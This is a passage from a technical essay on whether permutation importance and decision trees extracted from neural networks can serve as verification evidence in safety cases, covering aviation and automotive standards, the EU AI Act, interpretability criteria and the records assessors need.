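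Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to rules as evidence for clinicians. They argue that experts can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules, and they cite evidence that a doctor may distrust a rule even if it is right on every test case. This is an argument against using an extracted tree to win agreement, but it applies less to using one to find faults, since the diabetes tree revealed a dangerous local pattern that a ranking did not show.

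They also consider explanations useful mainly for validation. They see no role for explanations in showing that software is correctly built and gives repeatable results, and expect explanations to help with verification only if a project has specific explainability requirements. They do not develop the argument's claims about data quality and software correctness, and they state that the evidence does not justify using the network on patients. Clinical trials would often be necessary as well.

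### Who needs an explanation

An explanation that helps a developer may be useless to a regulator. McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups with an interest in explanations, including regulators, accident investigators, insurers, expert users and the people a decision affects. In a table they describe as illustrative, they suggest permutation importance for accident investigators and for expert users such as clinicians. For a regulator who has to approve a system, they suggest readable models, adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) and influential training cases.

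The table does not rule out permutation importance for approval, and the same paper argues that importance scores from DeepLIFT should matter to regulators. In the ventilator example, those scores helped raise questions about age and gender. McDermid and colleagues caution that a near-zero score for such a feature does not show that a model is unbiased. Withholding a characteristic from a model rarely removes the risk of bias, partly because other features can carry the same information. Similarly, a near-zero score for a sensor does not show that a braking model does not use it.

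The main limit McDermid and colleagues place on explanations is that an importance score can describe what a model does but cannot justify it. If the score for the ice flag is high because the training data contained only slow driving on ice, the score accurately reflects a bad decision about data collection, which only the people who made it can defend or correct. McDermid and colleagues therefore want explanations of the data and the design choices as well as the model.

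They also suggest keeping the safety case open after deployment, so that explanations of critical decisions in use can confirm or correct the assumptions made before approval. For the braking model, the engineer could check whether the tree predicted the model's output in a recorded near-collision. If it did not, the engineer would need to recheck the fidelity figure for that region.

### What aviation authorities ask for

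Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone further than most authorities in working out how to approve learned models. Its approach includes learning assurance, a set of planned checks on how developers specify, train and install a model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes the process. Conventional aviation software development follows a V-shaped sequence, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, forming a W.

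Both tools fit best in the step that verifies the trained model, where developers examine how well it generalises and where it fails, then pass the failures to the safety assessment. A later step checks the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, which may differ because developers often compress or convert a model to suit the hardware. An engineer who extracted a tree from the trained version should rerun the test queries on the final one. If any outputs differ, the fidelity figures cannot be reused unchanged.

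EASA treats explainability as another part of trustworthy AI. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, gives the agency's preliminary definition of explainability as the capability to provide people with understandable and relevant information about how an AI application reaches its results. An importance ranking or a small tree could provide such information. The definition sets no standard for accuracy, so meeting it would not establish that a tree is good evidence about a model. Cima and colleagues aimed to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation methods might fill, but their report is not binding and creates no expectation of approval.

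The formal rules are unfinished. EASA published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper, on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It proposed detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

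Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, are writing a separate industry standard through a joint committee they set up in 2019. Its main document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. That month, the committee's slides, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the policies from which researchers extract trees, has a target of June 2027.

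Uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence also exists outside Europe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, describes this uncertainty and evaluates current verification and validation methods.

### Cars, hospitals and the AI Act

For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI published in December 2024. It extends two older standards, one on faults in a car's electronics and one on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, and it calls for an argument that the AI system is acceptably safe. The braking model's safety case would need to address both hazards caused by faults, such as a failed lidar, and hazards that arise without one, such as a shortcut the model has learned.

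AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies to autonomous systems in general. Jia and colleagues explain that it follows the stages of machine learning development, lists the evidence to produce at each stage and provides standard argument patterns for developers to adapt. They find its objectives useful but say it gives too little detail on how to meet them. Two of them, Jia and Habli, helped write AMLAS.

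Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A hospital that uses a ventilator model would need to understand what the model's predictions mean and when they are unreliable. A readable tree in the developer's files would not satisfy this requirement unless the hospital received information it could act on.

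The dates changed in 2026, when the EU amended the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates for the high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in regulated products that Annex I covers | 2 August 2028 |

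The Act does not impose these requirements directly on cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take the requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA's proposal does this for aviation.

Developers would normally learn how to comply from technical standards. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

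Neither permutation importance nor tree extraction is established as a source of verification evidence. The AI Act names neither tool, ED-324 is unfinished, and AMLAS leaves much of the choice of method to the developer. Dalla Corte concludes that it is unclear which methods are both strict enough for aviation and practical to apply. Developers who use either tool should therefore expect to defend the method as well as the result. Jia and colleagues do this in their diagram by making "The choice of method for feature importance is reasonable" a separate claim with its own evidence.

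### Readable evidence and unearned confidence

A decision tree that fits on a page can make an assessor more confident in a model without making the model safer. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system without justification if its developers present an explanation as more rigorous or complete than it is. In a survey by Kaur and colleagues, false explanations did not make data scientists significantly more likely to oppose deployment, which suggests that experts are vulnerable too. On this view, a safety case might be better with a table of failed tests instead of the tree, because the table is harder to misread.

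Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, offer a way to keep explanations while guarding against this problem. They argue that explanations can serve as a form of evaluation if they meet three scientific standards:

1. An explanation must be falsifiable, so that a test could prove it wrong.
2. It must be reproducible, so that repeated analyses identify the same mechanism and small changes do not overturn it.
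3. It must be predictive, so that it states what the model will do in conditions that nobody has tested yet.

They assess four other families of methods and find that none currently meets all three standards. The same standards apply to permutation importance and extracted decision trees.

An extracted tree is easy to falsify because every leaf predicts an output for every input that reaches it. The three-byte tree for VPN traffic was a good explanation in this sense, because an experiment could prove it wrong and did. Claims based on permutation importance need more careful wording. "The model relies on closing speed" is too vague to test, but before running the test the engineer can write down a more specific prediction, such as "Shuffling closing speed on a new test set will add between 18 and 28 errors per 100 cases."

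Whether the results can be reproduced depends on the settings for both tools. Developers have to show which findings appear in most extractions and state how they computed any conditional scores.

The tools differ most in what they can predict. A tree predicts individual outputs, but an importance score is an average over a particular set of cases and predicts almost nothing about a single new input.

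Lee and colleagues show why prediction is needed as well as reproducibility. They imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. A neuron that responds to sentences about these doctors might represent "doctor" or "male", since both fit the data equally well. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another profession. The braking model has the same problem while radar and lidar agree, so the engineer has to test it on inputs where they disagree.

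In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it leads to a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and ask researchers to compare it with simpler methods. A tree that prompted the developers to record faster driving on ice would meet this standard, but a proof about a tree would not if direct tests of the model gave the same limit on failures.

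These standards resolve much of the objection, but only if the developers report the tests an explanation failed. Otherwise, a tree can look well tested because the safety case file includes only the tests it passed.

### What an assessor should require in the file

The file should allow someone outside the project to repeat the analysis. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) turns this into requirements that an assessor can check. For the data, the required records include the source, the people who collected and labelled them, the dates, the exclusion rules, every processing step, and the split between training and test data. For the model, they include the parameters, training settings, source code and software versions. In one experiment, the researchers used such records to rebuild a simple linear model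 in a spreadsheet and obtained the same line.

Complete records show that someone can repeat an analysis, but the analysis may still be wrong. Vonderhaar and colleagues did not test models that imitate other models because they considered them readable models put to a different use, so their experiments do not show whether an extracted tree matches the original model. The assessor therefore needs further records about the tree and the importance scores.

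The first is a complete list of random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices so its results can be repeated. The list should cover every shuffle and extraction, including those the developers did not use. Suppose a dangerous branch appears in 95% of the trees extracted from a model. Someone who extracts 20 trees with different seeds has a 64% chance of getting at least one without the branch, and could put that one in the file. To prevent this, the developers can fix the seeds in advance or report how often each finding appears across all the runs.

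The developers should describe the sampling distribution exactly, because calling it "random" does not specify it. They should give the assessor the range of each feature, the method for generating related features together, and the share of inputs from each hazard. For the braking model, this includes how often the two range sensors disagree and by how much. They should also supply the program that generated the inputs, so that the assessor can draw a fresh sample and measure fidelity independently. For permutation importance, they should supply the test set, the loss function, the groups of features and the expected ranking, dated before the first run.

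The developers should report fidelity separately for each hazardous region, giving the number of queries, the number of disagreements in each direction and an upper limit on the disagreement rate. The limits have to allow for the number of regions, because with 20 regions and a separate 95% limit for each, at least one limit is quite likely to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the developers can use a 99.75% limit for each. If a region has no disagreements in n queries, its limit is about 6/n instead of 3/n, so each region needs twice as many queries. A limit of 0.1% then takes about 6,000 queries per region, or 120,000 in all, which is practical when a query takes only computing time.

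Finally, the file should contain every prediction that the developers drew from a tree or a ranking, with the input, the expected output and the result. Suppose they tested 40 suspicious branches and the model behaved as predicted on 12. A file that listed only those 12 would make the tree look completely reliable, although 70% of its predictions failed. The 28 failures also show where the tree misrepresents the model. If most of them involve icy roads, the assessor should discount the tree as evidence about icy roads and ask for direct tests of the model in those conditions.
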